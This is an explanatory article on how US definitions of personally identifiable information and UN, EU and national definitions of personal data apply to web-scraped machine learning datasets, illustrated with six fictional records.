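# Personally Identifiable Information and Personal Data: How US and UN Definitions Apply to Machine Learning Datasets

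## What does it mean for a training dataset to contain personal information?

A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other material from which a machine learning model learns. The largest ones come from the public web, which is full of details about people, such as names, email addresses, photographs, job histories and illnesses. US government rules call these details "personally identifiable information" (PII), while the United Nations, the European Union and many national laws use "personal data". Researchers who inspect training datasets often write "personal information", a phrase that some statutes, including California's, also define for their own purposes. Many writers use the three terms interchangeably, but they come from different texts and may not cover the same things.

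### How curators build a web-scraped dataset

A web-scraped dataset is a collection that software gathers from websites, usually too large for people to inspect item by item. The first step is a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many dataset builders skip this step and use archives from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new one about once a month. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes uncompressed.

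The curators then extract the parts they want. For the English text dataset in *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots, they kept the main body of each page and dropped headers, footers and advertisements. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how curators built an image dataset called DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They extracted each image's web address and its alt-text, the short description that a website attaches for accessibility, and used the alt-text as the image's caption.

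The *CuraWeb* pipeline started with 184.9 billion documents. Its curators had 41.4 billion left after removing exact duplicates and 39.1 billion after blocking spam and adult sites. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents and used similar steps: rules of thumb about quality, a language classifier, and several rounds of deduplication. Nobody reads the pages at this scale, since spending one second on each of the 39.1 billion remaining *CuraWeb* documents would take one person more than 1,200 years.

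These filters test for language, repetition, spam and quality, so a page that lists the home addresses of an entire town can pass all of them. Some pipelines add a step aimed at personal details. *K2-V2* (2025) lists "PII removal" among its stages and reports that the stage eliminates almost no documents, which means that pages about people mostly stay in. The figure is a poor guide to how much personal information the curators removed, because it counts only whole documents, and deleting an email address leaves the rest of the page in place.

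The last stage is release. Text datasets are usually released as text, but CommonPool is released as a table in which each row holds an image's address, its caption and some technical data. Users run a script that downloads the images from their original websites, so the images they receive depend on when they run it. When Hong and colleagues downloaded a random subset of 12.8 million rows in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, but the captions of the missing images were still in the table. Taking a photograph offline keeps it out of later downloads from that address, but it doesn't remove the caption or the copies that earlier users made.

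### How people end up in the data

No one has to decide at any of these steps to include a particular person in the dataset. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whom the information is about, from the data uploader, who puts it online. The subject and uploader are often different people, and the subject may not know about the upload.

Researchers found an image in CommonPool of a military document showing a US social security number, and traced it to a social media account in the same person's name. The person had apparently published the document themselves, but the crawl collected a copy from a separate image host. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy. Résumés spread in a similar way. Their writers meant them for employers, but copies ended up on image hosts. Some also include details about other people, such as the writer's father, a referee, or children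 with their dates of birth.

Text corpora also contain personal information in bulk. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is an English dataset made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Its creators discarded pages with obscene words, placeholder text or fewer than five sentences. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) manually inspected the C4 documents in which their tools had flagged the most items. They found lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' names, US voter rolls with addresses, and family trees. The voter rolls were on the web and no filter removed them, but probably nobody chose to include them.

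CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, but many websites only began telling AI crawlers not to collect their pages in 2023 or later. Most of the résumé images that Hong and colleagues could date were online before 2022, so the people who posted them could hardly have expected them to be used to train image generators.

### Identifiers, linkability and identifiability

An identifier is a detail that points to one person. A direct identifier, such as a full name or passport number, does so more or less by itself. An indirect identifier does so only in combination with other details. For example, many people share a birth date or a postcode, but few share both.

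How well a detail identifies someone depends on the setting. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives surnames as an example. A surname may be enough to identify someone in an office, but "Smith" is not enough in the general population. Terminology also varies in borderline cases. The ICO counts a number that an organisation assigns to a person as an indirect identifier, presumably because a reader needs the organisation's records to link the number to the person.

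The same guidance gives the example of a table of six hospital patients that lists an age band, a hospital area in London and a diagnosis of COVID-19, but no names. Two patients are each the only one in their age band. Two more share an age band but were in different areas, so age and area together distinguish them. The remaining two have identical entries and can't be told apart. Isolating one row in this way, which the ICO calls singling out, does not by itself reveal who the patient is. But if the table covers the first week of the pandemic, when young patients were rare, a news story about a patient in their twenties might be enough to identify them.

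A record is linkable if other information can connect it to a particular person. The ICO also calls this the jigsaw effect. The best-known measurement is Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together are unique for 87% of the US population, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). Two genders, 365 birthdays and some 80 birth years give about 58,000 combinations, and most zip codes have far fewer residents than that, so most residents have a combination to themselves. Film ratings can also identify people. In 2006, Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers in a form it considered anonymous, and researchers matched some of them to known users by comparing them with public reviews on IMDb.

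A person is identifiable if someone could realistically connect the record to them, whether or not anyone has tried. According to the ICO, this does not require a name, since information can single out and affect a person whose name nobody knows. UK law, like the EU law it derives from, judges what is realistic by the means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. Identifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change while the record stays the same.

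Recent experiments suggest that the ability to identify people from text without their names has been changing quickly. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a language model strip the direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users and misnamed 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 synthetic interviews around real people's public details and removed all personal names. They then masked the remaining named entities, such as places and organisations, in a sample of the transcripts that models had been able to trace. At least one model could still name the person behind 85.3% of the transcripts in this sample.

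Both test sets over-represent people who are easy to find. The Hacker News users had published their identities, and Wen and Li drew on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages. The success rates therefore probably do not apply to the average anonymous poster. The low price of searching is a more general result. If the legal test takes account of cost, cheaper searching makes more people identifiable from the same forum posts.

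### The puzzle in the terms

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measures how often language models repeat contact details from their training data word for word. The paper uses the term "personal information" because it "encapsulates" the US definition of PII, the UN definition of personal data, and the definitions of other countries. An umbrella term is useful here only if those definitions differ.

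The US government's central definition, quoted in Health.mil's *What is Personally Identifiable Information (PII)?* (2021), covers information that someone can use "to distinguish or trace an individual's identity", alone or combined with other information that is linked or linkable to a specific individual. The United Nations' *Personal Data Protection and Privacy Principles* (2018) define personal data as "information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Both definitions allow for indirect identification. They differ subtly in that the US definition depends on what someone can do with the information, whereas the UN definition depends on whom it relates to. Subramani, Ghate and Diab do not work out which information would meet one definition but not the other. They refer back to the 2023 study of C4, which describes the definitions across countries as "vague and often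 conflicting" but does not say which records they conflict about.

### Six records

The six examples below are fictional, but a web crawl could plausibly collect records like each of them.

- Record A is a line from a chess club's contact page: "Marta Lindqvist, marta.lindqvist@example.org".
- Record B is a line from a server log that someone pasted into a technical forum. It gives an IP address, the number that marks a device's connection to the internet, and a time: 203.0.113.47, 14 March 2019, 21:07.
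- Record C is an unsigned post on a health forum. The writer lives in the small town of Eskmouth, drives a school bus, and has Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder.
- Record D is a news photograph with the caption "Minister Ilse Brandt opens the new hospital wing".
- Record E is an image of a résumé on an image-hosting site. It gives the writer's name, address and career, and also the names and birth dates of the writer's two children. Nothing on the site shows who uploaded it.
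- Record F is a map of the villages where a persecuted minority lives. It names no one.

The first three would reach a dataset as text. The other three are images, and in a dataset like CommonPool each would appear as a row with a link and a caption. The children's names in Record E are therefore not in the released table. They are in the pixels of an image that each user downloads separately, so a search of the captions would not find them.

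### Why the label matters

A curator who wants to remove "PII" or "personal information" has to define it in terms a computer can search for. Subramani and colleagues wrote search patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which all have recognisable formats. Patterns like these could flag the email address in Record A and the number in Record B, but they would miss the forum post in Record C, where the revealing details are ordinary words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit that used similar patterns, acknowledges that many kinds of PII have no fixed format, and that details that seem to identify nobody can do so when combined with information elsewhere on the internet. A curator can therefore adopt a broad definition of personal information and still search for only a small part of what it covers.

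The label also shapes what curators disclose. Subramani, Ghate and Diab report that many pretraining datasets have no documentation of personal information. The CommonPool curators did provide some, warning in their datasheet that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Downstream users can do little with such a warning, or with a claim that a dataset is free of PII, unless they know how the curators looked and which definition they used, since the same claim could be true under one definition and false under another.

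Legal duties depend only partly on whether a dataset is labeled as containing personal information. Each data protection law has its own definition of what it protects and its own rules about whom it binds, and neither has much to do with what a detection tool can find. Hong and colleagues point out that California's privacy law applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it might not cover the academic or nonprofit group that compiles a dataset like CommonPool, but it would probably cover a large technology company that downloads the same files.

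## How does US law define personally identifiable information?

*The PII Problem* (Schwartz and Solove, 2011) found no uniform definition of PII across US privacy laws, even though the scope of these laws typically depends on whether the data include PII. The definition that writers on datasets usually quote as the American one comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy on how federal agencies handle information, and not from a statute. Congress and the states have written other definitions for particular industries, kinds of data and groups of people, so a record can easily meet one definition but not another.

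### How the federal wording changed

OMB defined PII in 2006, after a theft of veterans' data. On 22 May, the Department of Veterans Affairs announced that data on up to 26.5 million veterans had been stolen from an employee's home. Mosquera (2006), in *OMB to agencies*, reported that OMB told agencies the same day to review their protections for PII. Seven weeks later, a second memorandum, M-06-19, gave agencies one hour to report any incident involving PII. Staff could meet that deadline only if they already knew what counted as PII, and the memorandum defined the term in a footnote (Evans 2006, *Reporting Incidents Involving Personally Identifiable Information and Incorporating the Cost for Security*).

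The footnote covers "any information about an individual maintained by an agency". Its examples include education, financial transactions, medical history, and information that someone can use to distinguish or trace a person's identity. Most of this comes from the Privacy Act of 1974, which has a nearly identical list in its definition of a "record", reproduced in the Federal Privacy Council's *Glossary*. But the Privacy Act also requires a record to contain the person's name or some other identifying particular, a condition Evans left out. In the 2006 wording, identifying details are only one example of PII, and a medical history seems to qualify simply because it is about someone and an agency holds it.

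A year later, OMB's M-07-16, *Safeguarding Against and Responding to the Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (Johnson, 2007), dropped the phrase "any information about an individual" and defined PII as information that someone can use to distinguish or trace an identity. A name, social security number or biometric record might do this alone, while a birth date or mother's maiden name might do it in combination with other details.

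The current definition is in Circular A-130, OMB's *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016). It keeps the 2007 test but removes the examples. It also broadens what the details can be combined with, from other "personal or identifying information" to "other information". For example, a reader could work out who wrote an unsigned post by combining its details with a school bus timetable, which is hardly personal information. OMB's *Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017), known as M-17-12, repeats the circular's definition and rescinds both earlier memoranda.

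The Office of Government Ethics still used the 2006 wording in a breach policy, OGE (2013), six years after OMB had replaced it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes PII in general terms as information that can distinguish or trace an identity "or that otherwise can be linked to an individual". The quoted phrase is closer to the 2006 wording than to the 2016 wording. A dataset paper that cites "the US definition" could therefore be relying on any of several texts.

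### What the phrases mean

OMB doesn't explain "distinguish", "trace", "linked" or "linkable". *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010) gives the fullest official explanation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, published it as Special Publication 800-122. It predates Circular A-130, but the phrases it explains are the same.

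To *distinguish* an individual is to identify them, for example by a name, passport number or fingerprint. A list containing only credit scores does not distinguish anyone, but adding ages, addresses and genders would probably make the people on it identifiable.

In the NIST guide, to *trace* an individual is to work out something specific about their activities or status, for example from an audit log of what users did on a computer system. This differs slightly from OMB's sentence, which refers to tracing a person's identity. Under NIST's definition, a forum user's complete posting history might be enough to trace them even if nobody knows their name.

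The words *alone or when combined* extend the definition to indirect identifiers. The town, job and disease in Record C, the anonymous health forum post, might together identify the writer, although none of them does so alone.

Whether data are *linked* or *linkable* depends on where the other information is. Data are linked if the other information is on the same system, or a closely related one, and no effective barrier separates the two. They are linkable if it is more remote, such as in an unrelated system in the same organisation, in a public record or anywhere a search engine can find it. Almost the entire public web can therefore count as "other information" for a scraped dataset. The email address in Record A is linked to Marta Lindqvist's name because both are on the same line. The post in Record C is linkable if, for example, a local newspaper has interviewed a bus driver with Fabry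 disease.

McCallister and colleagues also use a broader definition than OMB's, taken from a 2008 GAO report that merged the 2006 and 2007 wordings. The first part of the definition covers information that can distinguish or trace an identity. The second part adds any other information "linked or linkable to an individual", such as details of their health, schooling, finances or job. If a named patient's file records a case of flu, the diagnosis is almost useless for identifying the patient, so it might not be PII on a literal reading of OMB's sentence. It is clearly PII under the second part of the NIST definition because it is linked to a name.

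Agencies seem to follow the broader reading. The military health system's handout quotes Circular A-130 but takes many of its examples from the NIST guide, including race, religion, weight and "activities" when linkable to a person. Health.mil also counts information as PII whether or not it is public, and whether it identifies someone in a private or professional capacity. By that standard, the caption in Record D is PII because it names a government minister at a public event.

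### Deciding case by case

Neither OMB nor NIST lists everything that counts as PII. A 2010 memorandum on agencies' use of outside websites, quoted on the General Services Administration's page *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, says that the definition "is not anchored to any single category of information or technology". Circular A-130 requires agencies to assess the specific risk that someone could identify an individual by combining the information with other linked or linkable information.

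For Record C, an official would note the details in the post, consider what other information exists about school bus drivers in Eskmouth, and then judge how likely it is that someone could combine the two. The circular sets no numerical threshold for that likelihood and doesn't specify how skilled or determined the searcher should be, so two careful officials could reach different answers about the same post.

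Whether information counts as PII can also change over time. Under the 2010 memorandum, non-PII can become PII whenever additional information "is made publicly available". In 2016 OMB broadened this to information that "becomes available", in any medium and from any source, which seems to include a leaked or purchased database. Health.mil's handout still uses the 2010 wording. If the writer of Record C later appears by name on a charity's fundraising page, the old post can become PII, so an archived dataset can come to contain more PII even if nobody edits it.

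Strictly, the rule covers new information, not new tools. But an agency assessing the risk of identification would find it hard to ignore tools such as the AI agent that identified most of a group of forum users for a few dollars each. An assessment from 2016 may well need redoing, even for posts about which no new information has appeared.

Classifying information as PII does not determine how much protection it needs. In Johnson's example, the names and phone numbers in an office rolodex are PII but probably not sensitive, while the same details in the patient database of a clinic for contagious diseases probably are sensitive. McCallister and colleagues note that a published staff directory needs no confidentiality, although its contents are PII. A dataset audit that reports only the number of PII items leaves out how much protection they need, and a million business phone numbers may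 matter less than a few hundred diagnoses.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess the privacy impact of new computer systems that handle "information in identifiable form", a separate term from PII. OMB's guidance on the act, as reproduced by the Federal Privacy Council, includes indirect identification in this term where an agency "intends to identify specific individuals" by combining data. The definition of PII does not depend on intent, so an agency that collected forum posts to study slang, with no wish to know who wrote them, might hold PII without holding information in identifiable form.

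### Whom the federal definition binds

OMB addresses its circulars and memoranda to federal agencies. Circular A-130 applies to the executive branch, but agencies need not apply it to national security systems. NIST's guide is voluntary for everyone outside government. A company or university group that scrapes the web for its own purposes therefore has no duty under the circular or the guide, however much PII it collects. The people in the data may not be able to enforce these policies either. Johnson's memorandum, for example, stated that its requirements created no rights enforceable against the government.

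The definition can still apply to private organizations through federal contracts and grants. OMB's 2017 memorandum directs agencies to write breach-response terms into contracts with firms that hold federal information for them. It requires similar terms for grant recipients who collect or use PII within the scope of a federal award. A university lab that builds a dataset with federal money could therefore have to report a breach of PII, as OMB defines it, to the agency that funds it. These terms cover breach response and don't restrict what the lab may scrape.

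An agency that acquires someone else's dataset has to apply the definition itself. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires agencies to ensure compliance with privacy rules when an AI system will handle federal information containing PII. In 2024, OMB also asked the public how agencies should treat commercially available information that contains PII. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, was among those that replied (CDT 2024).

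None of this activity has changed the definition. The Federal Privacy Council's *OMB Guidance* lists memoranda up to November 2025, and judging by their titles, none of the later ones replaces the 2016 circular or the 2017 memorandum. In March 2026, GAO still treated Circular A-130 as the governing policy. It also reported that OMB had asked in January 2024 how privacy impact assessments could better address AI, but had issued no new guidance by January 2026.

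### Three ways to write a statutory definition

Most laws that bind private bodies have their own definitions. In their summary article *PII 2.0* (2012), Schwartz and Solove sort US definitions into three types: tautological, non-public and specific-types. A tautological definition in effect defines PII as information that identifies a person. A non-public definition depends on whether the information is already accessible to the public. A specific-types definition lists the kinds of information that count as PII, and the law does not cover anything missing from the list.

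The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act is an example of the non-public approach. It protects "nonpublic personal information" about financial institutions' customers, such as account balances, and largely excludes publicly available information.

**State breach-notification laws** are the clearest examples of definition by list. All fifty states require organisations to tell people about certain data breaches, and most of these laws define personal information as a name together with an item from a fixed list. The Massachusetts list covers social security numbers, driver's licence or state identity card numbers, and financial account or card numbers. California's longer list includes medical information, biometric data and genetic data. California's law also covers a username or email address together with a password that gives access to an account.

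Lists are easy to apply, and a curator could turn much of the Massachusetts list into search patterns. But they leave out a great deal. Record A contains a name and an email address, and Record E, the résumé, contains a home address, a career history and two children's birth dates. Neither contains anything on that list. The military document in CommonPool that showed a social security number would meet the state's definition if it also showed the name of a Massachusetts resident.

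**The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA)** also defines personal information with a list, but the Federal Trade Commission can extend it. The Commission's rule covers names, addresses, phone numbers, photographs and recordings of a child, and persistent identifiers, such as IP addresses, that can be used to recognise a user over time and across websites. Amendments published in April 2025 added biometric identifiers, including fingerprints, voiceprints and facial templates, and government-issued identifiers other than social security numbers. Most businesses had until April 2026 to comply.

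The list is broad, but COPPA applies to information that online services collect from children under 13. The children's names and birth dates in Record E would count as personal information under COPPA if a game had asked the children for them, but they come from a parent's résumé on an image host, so COPPA probably doesn't apply.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) uses a similar definition for the "individually identifiable health information" it protects. According to the definitions that the Federal Privacy Council reproduces, the information must relate to a person's health, care or payment for care, and it must either identify the person or there must be "a reasonable basis to believe" that someone could use it to do so. This wording can include indirect identification. But a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse must have created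 or received the information. GAO also notes that the law binds only health plans, providers, clearinghouses and the businesses that handle data for them.

Record C shows what this excludes. If a doctor in Eskmouth wrote in a patient's notes that the patient drives the school bus and has Fabry disease, HIPAA would very likely protect the note. But if the patient posts the same facts on an ordinary health forum, HIPAA doesn't protect the post, and a company that scrapes it is not normally subject to HIPAA.

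### The "ordinary person" test

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 takes the tautological approach. It bars video providers from knowingly disclosing a customer's PII, which includes information that "identifies a person" as having requested or obtained specific videos. The act does not specify what it takes to identify someone, and the appeals courts disagree on the answer, as Baloga observed in a public comment on federal privacy policy.

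In *Yershov v. Gannett* (2016), the First Circuit considered a news app that sent an analytics company the titles of the videos a user watched, along with the phone's identification number and location. The court held that this could be PII because the disclosure was reasonably and foreseeably likely to reveal who had watched the videos. The court therefore took into account the recipient's ability to match the number to a person.

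The Third Circuit took a narrower view the same year, in a case about Nickelodeon's children's website. It limited PII to information that would "readily permit an ordinary person to identify" someone's viewing. An IP address did not qualify, since most people can't use one to identify a viewer. The Ninth Circuit adopted this test in 2017, and the Second Circuit followed in *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025). In that case a website had sent Facebook the viewer's Facebook ID number in a string of code. Facebook could tell whose number it was, but the court thought an ordinary person looking at the code could not.

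The same IP address can thus be personal information under COPPA's rule but not PII under the video law, even on the same children's website. Record B, which has an IP address and a time but no name, would be unlikely to count as PII under the "ordinary person" test, even if it also listed a film. NIST, by contrast, lists IP addresses as examples of PII if they consistently link to one person or a small, well-defined group.

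The test also depends on what ordinary people can do, which is changing. Someone who could not have identified the writer of an anonymous post in 2016 can now ask an AI agent with web search to try. It's unclear whether a court would consider a writer identified this way to be "readily" identified.

### Broader definitions in California and Oregon

The newer state privacy laws apply across most industries and do not fit neatly into Schwartz and Solove's three types. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 defines "personal information" as information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that "could reasonably be linked" to one, directly or indirectly. The act lists examples, including IP addresses, browsing history and inferences about a person's preferences, but these count only if they meet the general definition.

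California therefore uses "personal information" in two senses. If Marta Lindqvist lives in California, her name and email address in Record A fit the general definition in the privacy act, unless the act's exclusion for publicly available information applies. They don't meet the definition in the state's breach-notification law, because the record has no password or other listed item. A dataset described as free of "personal information" under California law could therefore lack only the narrower kind and still contain a lot of the broader kind.

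Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since July 2024, uses the term "personal data", which covers data, derived data and unique identifiers that are linked or "reasonably linkable" to a consumer, or to a device that is itself connected to someone in a household. Derived data would include, for example, a guess about someone's health that a company generates from their purchases. Because the Act explicitly mentions devices, the number in Record B is more likely to be covered than it is under the video law, though someone would still need a reasonable way to connect it to a household.

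In both states, a "consumer" must also be a resident of the state, and a scraped web page often doesn't show where a person lives. Oregon excludes people who are engaging in commercial activity or acting as employers or employees, so a staff member's work email on a company's contact page may fall outside its law. Federal policy treats the same address as PII because it makes no exception for people acting in a professional capacity.

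These laws have brought US definitions closer to those used abroad. IAPP's *The changing meaning of "personal data"*, an older survey of 36 data protection laws in 30 countries, found US definitions relatively narrow and often limited to particular items. ACM USTPC, the US policy committee of a computing society, notes that many of the comprehensive state laws are modeled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Privacy laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island, which took effect on 1 January 2026, all define personal data as information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identified or identifiable individual.

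Schwartz and Solove had proposed replacing the existing US definitions with something similar. In *Defining Personal Data in the European Union and US*, they divide information into identified, identifiable and non-identifiable, and argue that the law should treat each category differently. The state laws use the language of identifiability, but mostly place identified and identifiable people under one definition.

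The American Privacy Rights Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2024, could have imposed a common federal definition. It would have protected "covered data", meaning information that identifies or is reasonably linkable to an individual or a device. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

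## How do the UN and national data protection laws define personal data?

Most countries with a general data protection law have a single definition of personal data that applies across industries. These definitions tend to cover information "relating to" an "identified or identifiable" person. The United Nations uses the same wording, and Subramani and colleagues treat "the UN definition of personal data" as a counterpart to the US definition of PII. But the wording is older than the UN texts that contain it, and those texts bind hardly anyone outside the UN. National statutes and the EU's courts explain its meaning in much more detail.

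### The 1990 guidelines

The UN's first text on the subject, the UN General Assembly's *Guidelines for the Regulation of Computerized Personnel Data Files* (1990), does not define personal data. The Assembly adopted the guidelines by resolution on 14 December 1990, and the UN's library catalogues the resolution under this title. "Personnel" seems to be a slip, since the guidelines concern data about anyone, not only employees. The draft that the Assembly adopted, Joinet's *Guidelines for the regulation of computerized personal data files* (1990), uses the terms "information about persons" and "personal data" without defining either.

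The omission probably mattered little at the time, because the guidelines concern files, and an organisation that kept a computerised file on people generally knew it. Curators of a web-scraped dataset do not set out to keep a file on anyone, so they need a definition to tell whether they hold personal data.

The guidelines were otherwise meant to apply broadly, covering public and private computerised files, and states could extend them to paper files and files on companies. Under one principle, nobody should compile data "likely to give rise to unlawful or arbitrary discrimination", including data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership. A general crawl of the web would be hard to reconcile with that principle. The examples do not include health, but Joinet did not present them as a complete list.

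In *Proposal for the updating of General Assembly resolution 45/95*, Brian Nougrères (2024), then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, acknowledges that the guidelines do not bind states, although governments have incorporated them into their own rules. She proposed a new version that covers "the processing of personal data" instead of files, partly because the 1990 text does not provide for organisations collecting data from people who live in other countries, which web crawlers do constantly.

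### The 2018 principles

The UN definition that dataset auditors cite comes from the *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), which brings together the heads of the organisations in the UN system. An inter-agency privacy group drafted the principles, and the board's High-Level Committee on Management adopted them on 11 October 2018, according to the CEB's *Personal Data Protection and Privacy*.

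The principles define personal data as "information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company or other legal person. The definition covers data in any form, so the names in the image of Record E, the résumé, are personal data, just as they would be in plain text.

The principles do not explain "relating to" or "identifiable". Record A is easy to classify because it contains a name and email address, but classifying the server log in Record B or the anonymous post in Record C requires guidance from another source. The principles are not compulsory even within the UN, whose organisations "are encouraged to adhere" to them.

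### The Secretariat's definition

The United Nations (2024) filled some of these gaps in ST/SGB/2024/1, a bulletin that sets the data protection policy for the UN Secretariat, its central administration. Secretary-General António Guterres issued it on 13 March 2024. The bulletin repeats the 2018 definition almost word for word, but also defines an identifiable person as someone whom others could identify, directly or indirectly, by "means likely to be used, such as reasonably available expertise, resources and time". These means include data that are already available.

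An official applying this test to Record C would consider how someone might realistically try to find a school bus driver in Eskmouth with Fabry disease, and what they would find. The reference to expertise matters because, with AI agents, more people can trace anonymous writers now than when Guterres signed the bulletin. If anything on the web connects the disease to a named driver, the post is probably personal data.

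The test uses a threshold, "likely", that OMB's definition of PII lacks, but the bulletin does not quantify it. The bulletin also does not specify whether the expertise and resources that count are the Secretariat's or anyone's. European courts have had to address this question under their own law.

**Sensitive personal data** are a subset of personal data. The bulletin's categories are:

- health
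- genetic or biometric data that uniquely identify someone
- ethnic origin
- gender identity
- sexual orientation
- political, religious or other opinions, beliefs or affiliations
- membership of a trade union
- migration status
- a person's finances

Record C falls in the health category if its writer is identifiable. Migration status and financial information, which are not in the EU's main list of special categories, reflect the UN's work with refugees and aid recipients. Read literally, "other opinions" would include a signed restaurant review and make a large share of the identifiable posts in any forum dataset sensitive. The drafters may have meant something narrower, but the bulletin gives no narrower definition.

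In 1990 the General Assembly wanted such data left out of files, with some exceptions. The bulletin allows the Secretariat to process it but requires an impact assessment first. An assessment is also required in any one of six other circumstances, which include processing large amounts of personal data, merging multiple datasets, and using "artificial intelligence, blockchain or other similar emerging technologies" to process data that the bulletin covers.

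A Secretariat department that wanted to train a translation model on scraped forum posts would therefore need an assessment for several reasons. The assessment should normally describe the project, its purpose and its safeguards, weigh the risks to the people in the data and to others, and consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It should also normally cover the option of not processing the data.

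### Data about groups

Record F, the map of a persecuted minority's villages, is the hardest of the six records to classify under a definition based on identifiable individuals. It names no one, and it singles people out only if a village is so small that its location points to a particular household. It could still help someone attack the villagers.

The bulletin puts such cases in a separate category, "non-personal data in a sensitive context", which covers information that does not relate to an identifiable person but may, because of its context, put individuals or groups at risk of harm. The 2018 principles had already suggested that UN organisations could use those principles as a benchmark for such data "where appropriate". The bulletin made this a duty for the Secretariat, which must follow its data protection principles for Record F as far as they apply, carry out an impact assessment,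 and delete the map when it no longer has a legitimate use for it.

The protection is weaker than for personal data in one respect, because individuals can request a copy, correction or deletion only of personal data that relate to them. A resident of one of the villages could not use this procedure to have the map removed, since the map does not relate to them as an individual.

Neither the US definitions in the previous section nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an equivalent category. One reason may be that the category is very hard to apply. The same map might be harmless in a peaceful country and dangerous after a coup, and a detection tool that searches for names or number formats would find nothing in it. A web crawl also contains a lot of information that could endanger a group in the wrong circumstances, such as the address of a women's shelter or the times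 of services at a minority's place of worship. The curators of a dataset with billions of pages cannot assess each one in context, as a UN office could with a few hundred maps.

### Whom the UN texts bind

The bulletin applies to the Secretariat and to contractors who process data on its behalf. The head of each department or office is normally its "data steward", a role much like that of a controller, who decides why and how to process the data. Other organisations in the UN system can issue their own policies in line with the 2018 principles.

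Companies and universities have no duties under either text when they scrape the web for their own purposes, but they can take on duties indirectly if they receive data from the UN. Before the Secretariat shares data outside the organisation, it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the recipient protects the data to an equivalent standard, which it can do by contract. A university lab that trains a model on refugee interviews from a UN office might therefore have to follow rules like the bulletin's for those interviews, but not for the web pages in the same dataset.

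People whose data the Secretariat holds also have limited ways to enforce the policy. They can submit a request through a central mechanism and must show that it is well founded. If the data steward refuses, they can usually seek a review by an internal committee, but the committee only recommends an outcome, and a senior UN official makes the final decision.

### The cybercrime convention

The UN also defines personal data in the Convention against Cybercrime, a treaty that could bind states. Its text, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" but does not define "identifiable".

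The treaty needs 40 ratifications and is not yet in force. Propp (2026) reported in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* on 4 December 2026 that 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it. The signatories include the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members, but not the United States.

Even if it were in force, the convention would do little to regulate training data, because it covers criminal investigations and prosecutions and the sharing of electronic evidence. If police in one country sent Record B to police in another, the log entry would probably be "traffic data" under the treaty, since it shows the origin and time of a communication. It would also be personal data if someone could identify the user. The treaty would not apply to a company merely because it copied the same log entry from a technical forum to train a language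 model.

### Where the wording comes from

The phrase in these UN texts dates from at least 1980, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*. The guidelines define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. Convention 108, a binding treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, uses the same words.

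The original explanatory report to the Council of Europe's Convention 108 defined identifiability more narrowly than most regulators do now. It described an identifiable person as someone others could easily identify, and excluded identification by "very sophisticated methods". The Council modernised the convention in 2018, and the new explanatory report instead considers whether identification would take unreasonable time, effort or resources. An AI agent that anyone can hire for a few dollars would probably count as a means of identification under the new test, whereas the old one might have excluded it as too sophisticated, despite its low price.

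Article 4(1) of the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed amending in 2025, is now the best-known version. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone is identifiable if others can identify them directly or indirectly, in particular through an identifier or factors specific to their identity. Identifiers include a name, an identification number, location data and an online identifier. The factors can be physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social, so Record C could count as personal data because of the writer's disease and occupation, even without any of the listed identifiers.

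*Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model* (2025) treats the GDPR's definition as a "supergroup" that contains both PII and "person-related data", such as age or gender. Its definition of PII covers only information that identifies someone directly, while OMB's also covers information that identifies someone indirectly. The gap between PII and personal data therefore looks much wider in papers that define PII narrowly than in the official texts.

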